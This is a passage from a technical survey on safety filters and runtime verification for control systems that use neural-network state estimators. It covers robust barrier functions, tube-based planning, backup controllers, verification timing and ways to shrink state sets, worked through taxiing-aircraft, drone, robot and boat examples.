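Nanayakkara and colleagues start from the effect of the error on the command. If the controller receives x̂ instead of x, it issues K(x̂) instead of K(x). Suppose the two commands differ by at most σ. The mistake can then lower the rate of change of h by at most σ|G(x)|. Their *robust* condition adds a margin that depends on G:

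F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + a h(x̂) ≥ γ₁|G(x̂)| + γ₂|G(x̂)|²

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers chosen by the designer. Where G is zero, the command has no effect on h, so a wrong command does no harm and the margin vanishes.

If σ is at most γ₁, the first term on the right covers the mistake and the original safe region remains safe. If σ is larger, the second term limits the damage. The uncovered part of the mistake is (σ − γ₁)|G|, and γ₂|G|² outgrows it when |G| is large, so the shortfall is never more than (σ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). The state then stays in the enlarged region where

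h(x) ≥ −(σ − γ₁)² / (4aγ₂)

For h = 1 − x², a = 1, γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.2, command errors of up to 0.5 are harmless. With σ = 0.9, the guarantee covers only h ≥ −0.2, so x could reach 1.095. For an aircraft on a runway that extends 10 m either side of its centreline, a region enlarged in this way could include the grass.

The filter can compute its command without a bound on the estimation error. The designer needs the bound only to work out σ and hence which region is safe. With unlimited commands, every ordinary barrier function also works as a robust one, whereas a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist. But a real rudder has limits, and large γ₁ and γ₂ can require more than it can deliver. They also make the command change more abruptly with the estimate, which increases σ and may reduce the error the filter can tolerate.

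In the corridor simulation, Nanayakkara and colleagues shifted the estimate so that the robot always seemed safer than it was. The ordinary filter failed with an error of 0.1 per component. The robust filter with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 was safe at that error, but the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and barely followed its planned path. In another simulation, the state started slightly outside the safe region. When the error exceeded a certain size, the state grew without limit under the measurement-robust filter but stayed bounded under the robust filter.

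Choosing γ₁ and γ₂ for the worst error makes the filter cautious everywhere. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) instead adjust them at every step. Their method draws 100 states within the current distance r of the estimate and computes the filtered command for each. σ is the largest difference between these commands and the command at the estimate. The method then tries many pairs of γ₁ and γ₂ and keeps the pair that enlarges the safe region least.

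This bound is not sound, because the 100 samples can miss the state whose command differs most. In the experiment, r also came from a 95% confidence interval computed by the robot's navigation software. If no pair brings σ down to γ₁, the guarantee again covers only an enlarged region.

The experiment used a tracked robot on a raised concrete platform with two obstacles. Without the extra terms, the robot drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 s. A version whose margins depended on h but not on the current error was safe in simulation but violated the limits on the real robot. Fixed values and the adaptive method were both safe, but the robot departed from the planned path for 35.8 s with fixed values and 16.6 s with the adaptive method.

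### The comparison on a one-dimensional system

Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN's filter with all three barrier filters on the one-dimensional system. They held the sensor error at its maximum, which keeps the true state at the bottom of the state set. The controller aimed for an estimate of −0.95 for the first 6 s, then 0.95 until 15 s.

| Filter | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe. Held the state back at the lower edge and let the estimate reach 0.95 at the upper edge. | Safe, with more caution where the state set grew. |
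| Measurement-robust | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN. | The optimisation failed to find a command. |
| Robust | Safe, but equally cautious at both edges. | Protected only an enlarged region. |
| Adaptively tuned | Left the limits at the lower edge. | Protected only an enlarged region. |

The sensor formula explains most of this pattern. With ε = 0.1, a true state of −1 produces an estimate of about −0.6, so a filter that keeps the bottom of the state set inside the corridor must stop the estimate there. At the upper edge, the whole state set for an estimate of 0.95 is inside the corridor, so the filter does not need to intervene. The robust filter's margin depends on the estimate but not on the size of the state set, so that filter cannot distinguish the two edges.

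The measurement-robust filter received the same state sets as GUARDIAN. If its barrier were h = 1 − x², its Lipschitz margins would make it stop the estimate at about −0.47 instead of −0.6. With ε = 0.2, it would fail as soon as the run started. At an estimate of 0, the state set runs from −0.70 to 0.48, so r is 0.70, but the condition allows at most 0.5 there. As a result, no command satisfies the condition, even though standing still would keep every state in the set well inside the corridor.

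Rober and colleagues chose this test themselves, and they acknowledge that the three rival methods were not designed for defence against attacks. The test favours a filter that uses local bounds, because the estimate is far more sensitive to sensor error at one end of the corridor. The rivals' results also depend on how the researchers tuned them. The main practical advantage of barrier functions did not matter in this test, because a value function is easy to compute in one dimension. Their ability to handle several command variables, which GUARDIAN's theorem does not cover, did not matter either. The test does show that bounding the state error is not enough if the filter then reduces the state set to a single radius.

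### Checking a set in a learned latent space

Barrier functions are hard to write down for complicated plants. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a quadrotor that carries a load on a rigid rod through a gate 1.2 m square. The state has 16 components, and no linear function of the state captures well how the clearance between load and gate depends on the rod's angles. They train an encoder network to compress the state into a vector z of eight numbers. In this *latent space*, they use linear barriers h(z) = w·z + b for vertical clearance, sideways clearance and swing energy.

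The filter starts with a box around the estimated state, which is a simple zonotope. It carries the zonotope through the encoder with the kind of linear enclosure that verifiers use for activation functions. This gives a centre c and directions g₁, g₂, … in the latent space. The smallest value of a barrier over the zonotope then has an exact formula:

minimum of h = w·c + b − (|w·g₁| + |w·g₂| + …)

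Each direction contributes independently, so the minimum of h over the set is its value at the centre minus the absolute value of each product w·g. If h is 0.05 at the centre and the three products are 0.03, −0.02 and 0.02, the minimum is −0.02. The estimate alone looks safe, but the set contains an unsafe latent point. The filter uses the same formula for the rate of change of h, because Wu and colleagues approximate the latent dynamics with linear equations.

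The set-based filter got the quadrotor and its load through the gate in all five test scenarios. A filter that checked only the estimate succeeded in one, and a filter with a fixed margin of 0.031 succeeded in two. In 135 of 3,324 barrier evaluations, the barrier's value at the estimate was non-negative but its minimum over the set was negative. The average gap between these two values was twelve times as large for vertical clearance as for swing energy.

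Wu and colleagues conclude that no single fixed margin suffices, but they used the average gap as their margin, which was bound to be too small in many cases. A margin of 0.094, the largest gap in the trials, would have covered all of them, though it would have been needlessly conservative about swing energy.

The formal guarantee does not yet cover the physical quadrotor. The filter allows for errors in the linear motion model, but the proof requires this allowance to be larger than the worst error weighted by the barrier's steepness. The worst error found in validation was 2.46, and the allowance is too small by 2.33, 1.48 and 0.67 for the three barriers. The encoder also takes a state as input, so a system with a camera would still need a learned state estimator and a verifier to supply the initial box.

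### Planning ahead with tightened constraints

Barrier filters check only the current rate of change. A *model predictive controller* plans a sequence of commands over the next several steps, issues the first one, and plans again when the next observation arrives. To make the plan robust, the designer tightens each constraint by the largest possible distance between the planned state and the true one.

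In a simplified example, an aircraft's controller directly sets its sideways movement in each one-second step. The state set runs from 4.2 m to 8.8 m, so its centre is 6.5 m and its half-width is 2.3 m. Wind can add up to 0.05 m per step. Keeping the true offset below 10 m requires a planned offset below 7.7 m now, 7.65 m after one step and 6.7 m after 20 steps, so a longer plan can use less of the runway.

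A *tube* prevents this steady growth. It is a band around the planned path that contains the true path under every permitted disturbance. The controller adds a correction to each planned movement, for example a tenth of the difference between the estimated and the planned offset, directed back towards the plan. If w is the true deviation from the plan and v the estimation error, the next deviation is

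0.9w − 0.1v + wind

With |v| at most 2.3 m and the wind at most 0.05 m, a deviation that starts within 2.8 m stays within 2.8 m, since 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.23 + 0.05 = 2.8. The planned offset can therefore be up to 7.2 m at any step, however long the plan. Stronger corrections would narrow the tube, but never below 2.3 m, because the controller cannot correct a deviation it cannot detect. The plan must also leave room for corrections, which can reach 0.51 m per step. If the aircraft can move at most 1 m sideways per step, the plan can use only 0.49 m of that.

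The usual proof that a plan will always exist reuses the previous plan. At the next step, the controller can drop the first command, keep the rest, and add a safe command at the end. This works if the estimation error stays within the bound the tube assumed, but a runtime verifier returns a new bound for every image. Suppose the aircraft is following a plan at 7 m, and the next image increases the half-width from 2.3 m to 3.5 m. The tube then needs 4 m, and the limit for the planned offset falls to 6 m. The old plan violates this limit, and the aircraft cannot move a metre inwards in one step. The optimisation therefore has no solution, even if the aircraft is exactly where the controller intended.

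The designer can avoid this by using the largest half-width that could occur anywhere on the route for all future steps, but that requires a bound computed before deployment and gives up much of the benefit of local bounds. Alternatively, the controller can compute every state the aircraft could have reached from the previous set and keep only those that are also in the new set. The resulting set always lies within the prediction on which the old plan was based. If the plan is a fixed list of commands that is safe for all predicted states and ends with the aircraft stationary in a safe place, the remaining commands stay safe even if the next image is too poor to narrow the set.

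If the controller keeps only the overlap, a single invalid state set can exclude the true state from all the following sets. GUARDIAN's guarantee, by contrast, can resume with the next valid set if the aircraft is still in the maximal safe set. An empty overlap does prove that one of the assumptions has failed, so the controller can use it as an alarm.

Daş and colleagues simulate a robust planner and two barrier filters, with position errors of up to 5 cm in one direction and 10 cm in the other. All three were safe. On a measure where lower is better and the planner scores zero, the adaptive filter scored 199 and the filter with fixed margins scored 466. The error bounds stayed the same throughout, so the simulations did not test what happens to a plan when the state set suddenly grows.

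### Choosing among a few actions

If a controller has only a few possible actions, a verifier can bound the value of each one directly, without a state set. Everett and colleagues did this in 2020 for networks that predict the future reward of each action. Suppose that over all observations in the perturbation set, the predicted value of keeping speed is between 2 and 9, and that of slowing down is between 4 and 6. The agent slows down because that action has the higher lower bound. Whatever the unperturbed observation is, the predicted value of keeping speed is at most 9 − 4 = 5 higher than that of slowing down.

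These limits apply to the network's predicted reward, just as output bounds apply to the estimated state. If the network predicts a high reward just before a collision, the lower limit there will also be high. The counterpart of e would be a bound on the difference between predicted and actual reward, which is hard to obtain because the actual reward depends on everything that happens afterwards.

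A controller can also act on the worst state in the set. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, study small drones that follow fixed routes and avoid each other by slowing down, holding speed or speeding up. Interference with satellite navigation can shift each reported position by up to 60 m per axis and each reported speed by up to 2 m/s, with both limits scaled by a severity between 0 and 1. If the designer assumes a severity of 0.5, each drone is within 30 m of its reported position on each axis. A formula gives the worst case for each pair of drones by shifting their reported positions towards each other and increasing their closing speed as far as the bounds allow.

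Zongo and Wei use this worst case in two ways. In *action filtering*, a barrier function checks the trained controller's action against the worst case and replaces it if necessary. In *observation filtering*, the controller receives the worst case as its input, and its action is not overridden. In simulations with about 65 drones per run, observation filtering cut by 90% the number of times two drones came within 100 m of each other, while action filtering made almost no difference. Action filtering's performance also depended heavily on how the barrier weighted distance against closing speed. According to Zongo and Wei, the two methods performed differently because the controller had learned in training to respond to encounters early and over many steps, and the barrier overrode those responses one second at a time.

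The reduction has been shown only in experiments. There is no proof that the trained controller responds safely to the worst case, and the formula doesn't always find the worst case. If two drones report positions 200 m apart on one axis and 10 m apart on the other, the formula moves each by 30 m per axis, which leaves them 140 m and 50 m apart, a distance of 149 m. They could be only 140 m apart, because the 10 m difference could be zero.

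Observation filtering also needs a single worst case. A drone that is too close to the one ahead should slow down, but slowing down could be unsafe if the drone behind may also be too close. The same conflict arises when a state set reaches both edges of the runway.

### Switching to a backup controller

*Runtime assurance* runs an untrusted controller until a monitor switches to a simpler backup that is proven safe. The designer must determine the *recoverable set*, the states from which the backup can still keep the plant safe. The monitor must switch before the true state leaves this set.

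For an aircraft that can brake, the backup could be a full stop. At 5 m/s, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², the aircraft needs 12.5 m to stop. If its heading is 10° outwards, it moves 2.2 m closer to the edge while braking, plus 0.1 m if the switch takes a tenth of a second. With headings of up to 10°, the monitor should therefore trigger braking as soon as the largest offset in the state set exceeds about 7.7 m. With the state set from 4.2 m to 8.8 m, it would already be too late to guarantee that the aircraft stops before the edge. Braking needs no state estimate, so an attack on the camera cannot interfere with it.

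The monitor needs a prediction of the states the plant could be in by the next check. The 2021 scheme by Wang and colleagues predicts these states from the network's output bounds. If all the predicted states are recoverable, the untrusted controller can keep control until the next check.

This works as long as the attack stays within ε. If an attacker can replace a whole sensor reading, it may be impossible to decide when to switch. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of control software for mobile phone networks, gives a condition for this case. Suppose an attacker controls q unknown measurement channels and there is no noise. The monitor can then decide correctly only if the measurements still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2q channels are removed.

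The factor of two comes from an ambiguity. If one sensor puts the aircraft 2 m from the centreline and another puts it 9 m away, either one could be false while the other is true, and the readings are identical in both cases. No monitor can tell the two cases apart, however good its model or fast its computer. A third independent sensor resolves the conflict if at most one of the three is false.

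Al-Eryani points out that the monitor doesn't need the complete state. To decide whether to brake, it may need the offset and heading but not the position along the runway, and fewer uncompromised channels may be enough. The condition is also easier to meet if the designer knows that the attacker can't reach certain sensors. If those sensors alone determine the safety-relevant quantity, any number of the others can give false readings.

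An aircraft that steers by one camera fails the condition if an attacker can replace the whole image, so it needs either a credible ε or other sensors. If the readings are still ambiguous, the monitor can check every state consistent with them and brake if any is close to the edge of the recoverable set. The monitor then never misses a real danger of leaving the runway, but an attacker who can make the readings consistent with a dangerous state can stop the aircraft on the runway at any time.

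## Whether the bounds arrive in time

All the filters and planners described so far need a state set before they can choose a command. While the computer computes that set, the aircraft keeps moving under the previous command. The designer has to know how long the calculation can take and decide what the controller should do if it doesn't finish in time.

### The cost of one set of bounds

GUARDIAN's landmark estimator is small enough to count the multiplications. It has 12 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons and four outputs, so evaluating it once takes

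12 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 4 = 69,632 multiplications

Interval propagation takes about twice as many multiplications as one evaluation of the network. Linear relaxation takes about 2.1 million, as many as 30 evaluations, if the verifier uses backward passes to get the limits for the second hidden layer. Three quarters of those multiplications are for that layer, because each of its 256 neurons needs its own lower and upper limit. A third hidden layer of 256 neurons would raise the total to about 38 million, or 280 evaluations of the larger network. The backward pass from each neuron in the new layer has to go through a full 256 × 256 matrix, which is why CROWN's running time grows with the cube of the layer width. A desktop processor can still do 38 million multiplications in a few hundredths of a second or less.

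Interval propagation and plain CROWN need nearly the same amount of computation for every image, so an engineer can measure their running time before deployment. The running time of branch and bound depends on the image, and at worst it doubles with each unstable neuron. Good rules for choosing which neuron to split usually keep it far lower, but the engineer can't rely on that for a new image. An attacker who can alter the image might also choose one that slows the search.

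The search should therefore stop at a fixed time. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) uses a verifier that stops at a set limit and returns the parts it has proved and those it hasn't. For an estimator, the output bounds reached by then are still sound.

### From bounds to a command

Once the state set is ready, the safety filter has to find the worst state in the set. Suppose the value function is stored on a grid with a spacing of 0.2 m in offset and 1° in heading. A state set 4.6 m wide that covers 20° of heading contains about 460 grid cells. The filter has to check each cell for the controller's command and, if that command fails, for the alternatives, which takes a few thousand look-ups at most. With six state variables and 20 cells in each direction, it would have to check 64 million cells for each command. The derivative-free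 search that Rober and colleagues suggest examines far fewer points but may miss the worst state.

Computing the value function takes much more work, but the designer does that before deployment. A grid with 101 points per variable needs about 4 MB of memory for three state variables and 4 TB for six, at four bytes per number. This exponential growth in memory doesn't slow down a control step, but it limits which machines can store the table. The table also applies only to the safety limits it was computed for. If a broken-down vehicle blocks part of the runway, the table no longer describes where the aircraft can safely go.

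Some methods move part of this work back into the control loop. In *From Global to Local* (2026), a method for verifying learned reachability results, one stage must repeat its check at every 0.1 s step because an opponent keeps moving. A 12-dimensional certificate computed in advance would reduce that stage to a single interpolation, but the table would need a trillion entries even with only ten points per variable.

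### GUARDIAN's measured times

Rober and colleagues report the total calculation time per control step on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700K processor, a model from 2015.

| Task | Time per step | Share of the 0.1 s control period |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.032 ± 0.003 s | 32% |
| Landmark vehicle | 0.0042 ± 0.0003 s | 4% |

The landmark task has more state variables, but it runs almost eight times faster. Rober and colleagues attribute this to its smaller estimator.

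On average, both times leave a lot of room. But whether the bounds always meet the deadline depends on the slowest step, and the figure after the ± describes only the typical variation. The computer ran Ubuntu, an ordinary desktop operating system, which can interrupt a program to run something else. At ten steps a second, a delay that affects one calculation in 100,000 would occur about once every three hours. The first calculation may also be much slower than the rest, because jax_verify can compile a calculation when it first runs. The designer should trigger this compilation before the aircraft moves.

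### Larger images

The taxiing network receives 128 grey values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values, or 1,176 times as many. The time needed to compute the bounds and the width of the bounds would not necessarily grow by the same factor.

An extra layer could average each block of 28 × 14 pixels over all three colours, reducing the large image to an 8 × 16 image that the existing network can use. This adds only 150,528 multiplications to an evaluation. If every value in the large image is within ε of its clean value, so is every average, and the output bounds are exactly as wide as before.

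This network would gain nothing from the larger image. A network that uses the additional detail needs many more neurons, which increase the time and memory needed for verification. A convolutional layer with 64 filters and an output of 112 × 112 positions has 802,816 neurons. If the verifier ran a backward pass from each of them and stored a coefficient for every input value, it would need about 480 GB for a single set of limits. In the first few layers, it can skip most of these coefficients because each neuron depends only on nearby pixels. In deeper layers, where a neuron may depend on the whole image, the verifier can use interval propagation for the intermediate limits, which is fast but makes the final bounds looser.

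GUARDIAN's time of 0.032 s shows that runtime bounds are practical for a small network with a heavily reduced image, but it gives little indication of how long a full-sized vision network would take.

### How delay enters the state set

A state set describes where the aircraft was when the camera took the image. At 5 m/s, the aircraft moves 0.16 m during the 0.032 s of calculation. GUARDIAN's state set has no term for this movement.

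Most of the 0.16 m is along the runway, where it does little harm. The sideways movement is 0.03 m at a heading of 10° and 0.08 m at 30°, which can still matter near the edge of the maximal safe set. In the earlier example, with the aircraft 6.4 m to the left and heading 30° left, the value function is about 0.1 m. If the rudder is straight during the calculation, this margin shrinks by 0.08 m. A delay of a whole control step would reduce the value to about −0.15 m, and the filter might then have no command that keeps the aircraft on the runway.

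Speed makes the problem worse. At 70 m/s, roughly the speed of an airliner at touchdown, 0.032 s corresponds to 2.2 m.

The designer can allow for the delay by moving the state set forward in time. The computer uses the equations of motion and the command the aircraft is following to predict where each state in the set will be when the new command takes effect. If the set contains offsets from 4.2 m to 8.8 m and headings from straight ahead to 10° left, its outer limit moves to about 8.83 m after 0.032 s. The inner limit stays at 4.2 m, apart from a small allowance for disturbances, because headings near zero barely change the offset. Widening the set by 0.16 m on each side would also be sound, but more conservative.

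Calculation times vary, so it is easier to make the delay constant. The controller can wait until the start of the next control step to apply each new command, even if the calculation finishes early. The prediction then always covers exactly one step, and the outer limit in the example moves to 8.89 m. GUARDIAN's theorem still applies if the filter uses the predicted set and that set meets the theorem's size condition, because the predicted set contains the true state when the command takes effect.

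The delay starts when the camera takes the image, but the 0.032 s covers only the calculation. Exposure, data transfer and image resizing also add to the delay. At 5 m/s, a 0.01 s error in the image timestamps makes the predicted position along the runway wrong by 5 cm.

### Runtime reachability on a robot and a boat

Two teams have run similar calculations inside a working control loop, computing guaranteed sets of future states while a vehicle was moving. Neither team bounded the output of a learned state estimator.

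*POLAR-Express* (2023) describes a tool that computes the states a plant can reach under a neural-network controller. At each control step, the tool encloses the network's output in a polynomial plus an interval that covers the approximation error, then does the same for the plant's motion. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, ran the tool on a laptop alongside a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. The robot's controller, which had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, had learned to turn left in a space without obstacles. The team then added obstacles. Every 0.2 s, the program computed the reachable set, and if the set touched an obstacle, a backup controller took over and steered around it.

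With the default ten-step prediction, the robot avoided collisions in tests with one obstacle and with several. Predicting further ahead made it react earlier but lengthened the calculation, which at 15 steps took 0.26 s, more than the 0.2 s available. Longer predictions also made the system more cautious, because errors in the computed sets accumulate. With 30 steps, the backup controller was active for 32% of the run instead of 27%, and the run took about 89 s instead of 78 s.

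Yang and colleagues counted a setting as fast enough if its average time was below 0.2 s, so many individual checks could still be late. A late check matters little at the robot's top speed of 0.22 m/s, because the robot moves only 4.4 cm in 0.2 s. Faster vehicles need a stricter standard. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) presents a safety architecture for autonomous vehicles in which the reachability calculation has real-time guarantees, and notes that related work on motion planning lacks them.

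The robot's program also started each prediction from a single estimated position. Starting from a set of states would make the reachable sets larger and probably slower to compute. *POLAR-Express* reports this effect for α,β-CROWN combined with a separate tool for the plant's equations. α,β-CROWN was fast on its own, but its loose bounds slowed the calculation of the following steps.

The second system ran outdoors, on a small uncrewed boat on the Charles River near MIT. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (Mahesh, Paine and colleagues, 2024) reports over 80 missions during 2023. Ten times a second, a program estimated the disturbances on the boat from recent measurements and used jax_verify to bound the boat's future positions. In some tests the team towed a bucket behind the boat or cut the power of its thrusters, and the predicted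 sets changed to reflect the slower motion.

To save time, Mahesh and colleagues left collision avoidance and other guidance goals out of the prediction and assumed that the boat would follow its current line. They considered this acceptable for short predictions. Near another vessel, however, the boat might turn away from the line and could then leave the predicted set.

The boat's software ran on two computers with different messaging systems, and nothing guaranteed when a message would arrive. In early tests, delays spread through the system and made the boat perform poorly. The team responded by running each process as often as possible and making it tolerate irregular timing. But frequent calculation doesn't help if the data are old, and the satellite positioning updated only five times a second. At 1 m/s, the boat could move 0.2 m between position readings while the reachability program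 ran twice. Other sensors filled the gap, but their errors affected the starting set.

The program on the boat was a monitor and did not replace commands, so a late result meant a late warning. In a safety filter, a late result leaves the vehicle without a checked command for that step.

### Reusing earlier results

Successive camera images are often similar, so a verifier may be able to reuse earlier results instead of starting again each time. Wei and Liu study how to do this and give the example of a network with one input. For inputs between −5 and −1, its output lies between 2 and 10, and the output can change at most twice as fast as the input. If the input set shifts by 1, the output can move by at most 2, so the new outputs must lie between 0 and 12, and the verifier doesn't have to run again.

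The verifier can also bound a larger set in advance to allow for such changes. For inputs between −6 and 0, the bounds are 0 and 12, and they stay valid as long as the current input set is inside that range. One processor can compute the next enlarged set while another uses the current one. If the verifier has split the input set into parts, it can keep the same division at the next step and recompute only the parts that have changed.

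Wei and Liu tested these methods on a network that predicts human motion from nine inputs and on an image classifier. The table shows the average time per step for their fastest combinations.

| What changes between steps | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Range of one input to the motion network | 11.2 s | 0.95 s |
| Brightness of the classifier's image | 64.0 s | 36.9 s |
| All the motion network's weights, slightly | 11.6 s | 0.43 s |
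| Only the motion network's last layer | 11.4 s | 0.12 s |

The paper's headline speedup of up to 100 times comes from the last row, which covers retraining only the final layer. A deployed state estimator normally keeps its weights and receives new images, as in the first two rows. The methods were about 12 and 1.7 times faster there, but the 12-fold speedup came with a drop in the verified share of the input set from nearly 100% to 97%. Without that drop, the time was 1.4 s. Verification in both rows is still far too slow for a control step of 0.1 s, although the tests used branch and bound, which is much slower than a single CROWN pass.

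The image test used only the method that keeps the earlier division. The other two need a part of the input set for which the verifier has already proved the desired property, and the classifier often violated that property. An estimator has no such property to violate, so a designer could use all three methods.

How well old bounds can be reused for a camera depends on how much the image changes. Suppose the estimated offset changes by at most 0.5 m per unit of grey value in each of the 128 pixels. If no pixel has changed by more than 0.01 since the last verified image, the estimate for any observation in the new box is within 128 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.64 m of the old output bounds. Bounds of 4.9 m and 8.1 m become 4.26 m and 8.74 m, and computing them only requires comparing two small images. If the edge of a painted dash crosses ten pixels and changes each by 0.3, those pixels add another 1.5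 m on each side. At taxiing speed, the dashes move through the image constantly, so old bounds are probably useful for only a few steps.

Reuse may be more valuable for work outside the control loop. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) speeds up branch and bound after a designer has modified a network, for example by storing its weights with less precision to fit a small onboard computer. Its tool, IVAN, records how the verifier split the original problem, drops the splits that helped little, and starts from the rest when verifying the modified network. In a four-neuron example, this cuts the number of bounding calls from nine to three. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with a maximum speedup of 43 times. A designer who has proved a clean-input error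 bound by verifying thousands of small cells could use the same idea to repeat the proof after each update.

### Competition timeouts and control deadlines

Verification tools have improved quickly, partly because of an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares thirteen tools on common hardware. α,β-CROWN came first, NNV fifth and CORA sixth. The benchmarks include the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, as well as a vision transformer and the image classifier VGG-16. The standard version of VGG-16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and has about 138 million weights. The inclusion of such networks shows only that tools attempt to verify them.

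The proposer of a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits for one benchmark can total up to six hours. The organisers give the example of 100 problems with 3.6 minutes each. A controller that runs ten times a second takes 2,160 steps in 3.6 minutes.

The scoring also doesn't match a controller's needs. A tool gets ten points for a correct answer whether it takes one second or the full 3.6 minutes, so its developers have no reason to make easy problems faster. If the tool runs out of time, it gets zero points and moves on to the next problem, but an aircraft would still need a command at that moment. Tools in the competition also only have to determine whether a property holds, which they can often prove without the tight bounds that a state set needs.

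Most of the tools, including the first six, ran on a rented server with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Few small robots can carry that much computing power. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time and adjust the time limits to allow for it. This adjustment is reasonable for a control loop too, since a tool can load the network once and keep it in memory for the whole journey.

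The competition is therefore a good guide to which tools can handle a given type of network, and to what a designer could prove before deployment. To find out whether a tool is fast enough for runtime use, the designer has to time it on the onboard computer, with the actual estimator and many different images.

### When no bound arrives

The simplest precaution is to compute quick bounds first. Interval propagation can give the controller a valid but wide state set almost immediately. The controller can then run CROWN and use any remaining time to improve the slopes or split neurons. At the deadline, it uses the tightest bounds found so far.

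This doesn't help if the program crashes or the image never arrives. The controller can then use the last state set to predict where the aircraft could be now. Suppose the last set contains offsets of up to 6 m on either side and headings of up to 10° either way. If the rudder is straight, each missed step adds about 0.09 m to the largest possible offset. Disturbances also widen the range of possible headings slightly. The predicted set stays valid as long as the last set was valid and the aircraft follows the assumed equations of motion.

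The controller also needs a command that is safe for every state in the growing set. Repeating the last command can be dangerous. If the aircraft is heading 30° left and the filter has just issued full right rudder to turn it away from the left edge, repeating that command for five seconds would leave it heading 30° right, towards the other edge. Passing the estimate-based command through unchecked would remove the protection while the system has a fault.

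If the aircraft can brake, it should do so before the predicted set grows so large that some state in it could end up beyond the edge. With the set above and the 12.5 m braking distance from the earlier example, the controller can steer straight for about 1.5 s while it waits for a new bound. If none arrives by then, it has to brake. A separate timer should trigger the brakes if no checked command arrives, because a program that has stopped responding can't detect its own failure.

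A late bound may do no harm when the aircraft is far from the runway's edge. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes how a vehicle that rarely needs correcting, such as a car cruising on a motorway, can run its reachability analysis only occasionally and rely on an invariant set in between. A designer can calculate how long the taxiing aircraft could go without a check. If the state set contains offsets of up to 2 m and headings of up to 5° either way, the rudder could be fully in the wrong direction for 22 steps (2.2 s), and full opposite rudder would then still keep the aircraft on the runway. With an offset of 8.8 m and a heading of 10° outwards, the correction would have to start almost immediately.

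The controller can compute this time from every new state set and use it as the deadline for the next set. In the middle of the runway, it could then give the verifier a second or more to compute tighter bounds, whereas a fixed deadline of 0.1 s would force the controller to accept loose bounds even there. But the image is older when a longer calculation finishes, so the controller has to predict the resulting set further forward, which may cancel some of the improvement.

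## Why the sets are too large and how to shrink them

More computing time tightens the output bounds, but a state set can be too large even when those bounds are exact. In the one-dimensional example, the bounds are the exact range of the estimator's output, yet the set for an estimate of −0.95 is 0.789 wide in a corridor 2 wide. A designer has to find out what makes the sets large before trying to shrink them.

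| Source of excess size | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's relaxation | Better slopes, splitting | Computing time |
| Boxes that ignore links between state components | Zonotopes, or limits on combinations of components | More limits to compute and a harder search for the worst state |
| Perturbation sets with images no camera could produce | Sets based on lighting or camera geometry | A model of the disturbance, and less protection against attacks |
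| One error bound e for all states | A separate bound for each region | More recorded runs, or more cells to verify |
| Sets built afresh at every step | Overlap with the states reachable from the previous set | One invalid set can make later ones invalid |

### Measuring the relaxation

In the taxiing example, the output bounds for the offset are 4.9 m and 8.1 m, and widening them by e = 0.7 m on each side gives a state set 4.6 m wide. Suppose a gradient search through the perturbation set finds one image with an estimate of 5.3 m and another with 7.6 m. Since the network produces both estimates and its output cannot leave the verifier's bounds for any image in the set, the true lower limit is between 4.9 m and 5.3 m, and the true upper limit is between 7.6 m and 8.1 m.

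The set's 4.6 m width has three sources. The error bound e contributes 1.4 m, the network's response to the images in the box contributes at least 2.3 m, and the relaxation contributes at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 m. Even a perfect verifier therefore could not make the set narrower than 3.7 m. The relaxation may contribute less than 0.9 m, because a better search might find an image for which the network's estimate is 7.9 m.

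Such searches take too long to run inside a control loop, but a designer can run them beforehand on a few thousand recorded images. The images should include some to which the network is especially sensitive, such as those taken over the gaps between painted dashes.

Estornell and colleagues estimate the excess from random samples instead of a search. For each state component, they take the distance from the computed limit to the nearest sampled state, then add up these distances. Random samples rarely come as close to the extremes as a gradient search does, so this method tends to overstate the excess. In their Acrobot test, the excess grew fastest for the controller trained on the largest images. They suggest that large images may be harder to bound, or that this controller may behave less predictably. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each image size had its own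 controller. They also examined the intermediate image bounds and found that combining the separate objects into one scene added little excess. A designer can find the loosest stage of any calculation by comparing bounds with samples after each stage.

### Links between offset and heading

A sideways shift of the centreline in the image could mean a larger offset or a different heading. Suppose the states that fit the current image lie along the line

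offset = 6.5 + 2.3t metres, heading = 5 − 5t degrees outwards, with t between −1 and 1

The smallest box around this line contains offsets from 4.2 m to 8.8 m and headings from 0° to 10°. Its worst corner combines 8.8 m with 10°, but on the line the heading is 0° at 8.8 m and reaches 10° only at 4.2 m. An aircraft that brakes from that corner moves another 2.2 m outwards, to 11.0 m, which is off the runway. Braking from any state on the line keeps the aircraft on the runway with at least 1.2 m to spare.

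A verifier can preserve the link between offset and heading by returning a zonotope. It can also bound the offset plus 12.5 m times the heading in radians, which is roughly the offset at which the aircraft would stop. This extra bound cuts the dangerous corner off the box. The designer should measure the clean-input error of this combination directly, because adding the separate error bounds for offset and heading would assume that both errors peak at the same time.

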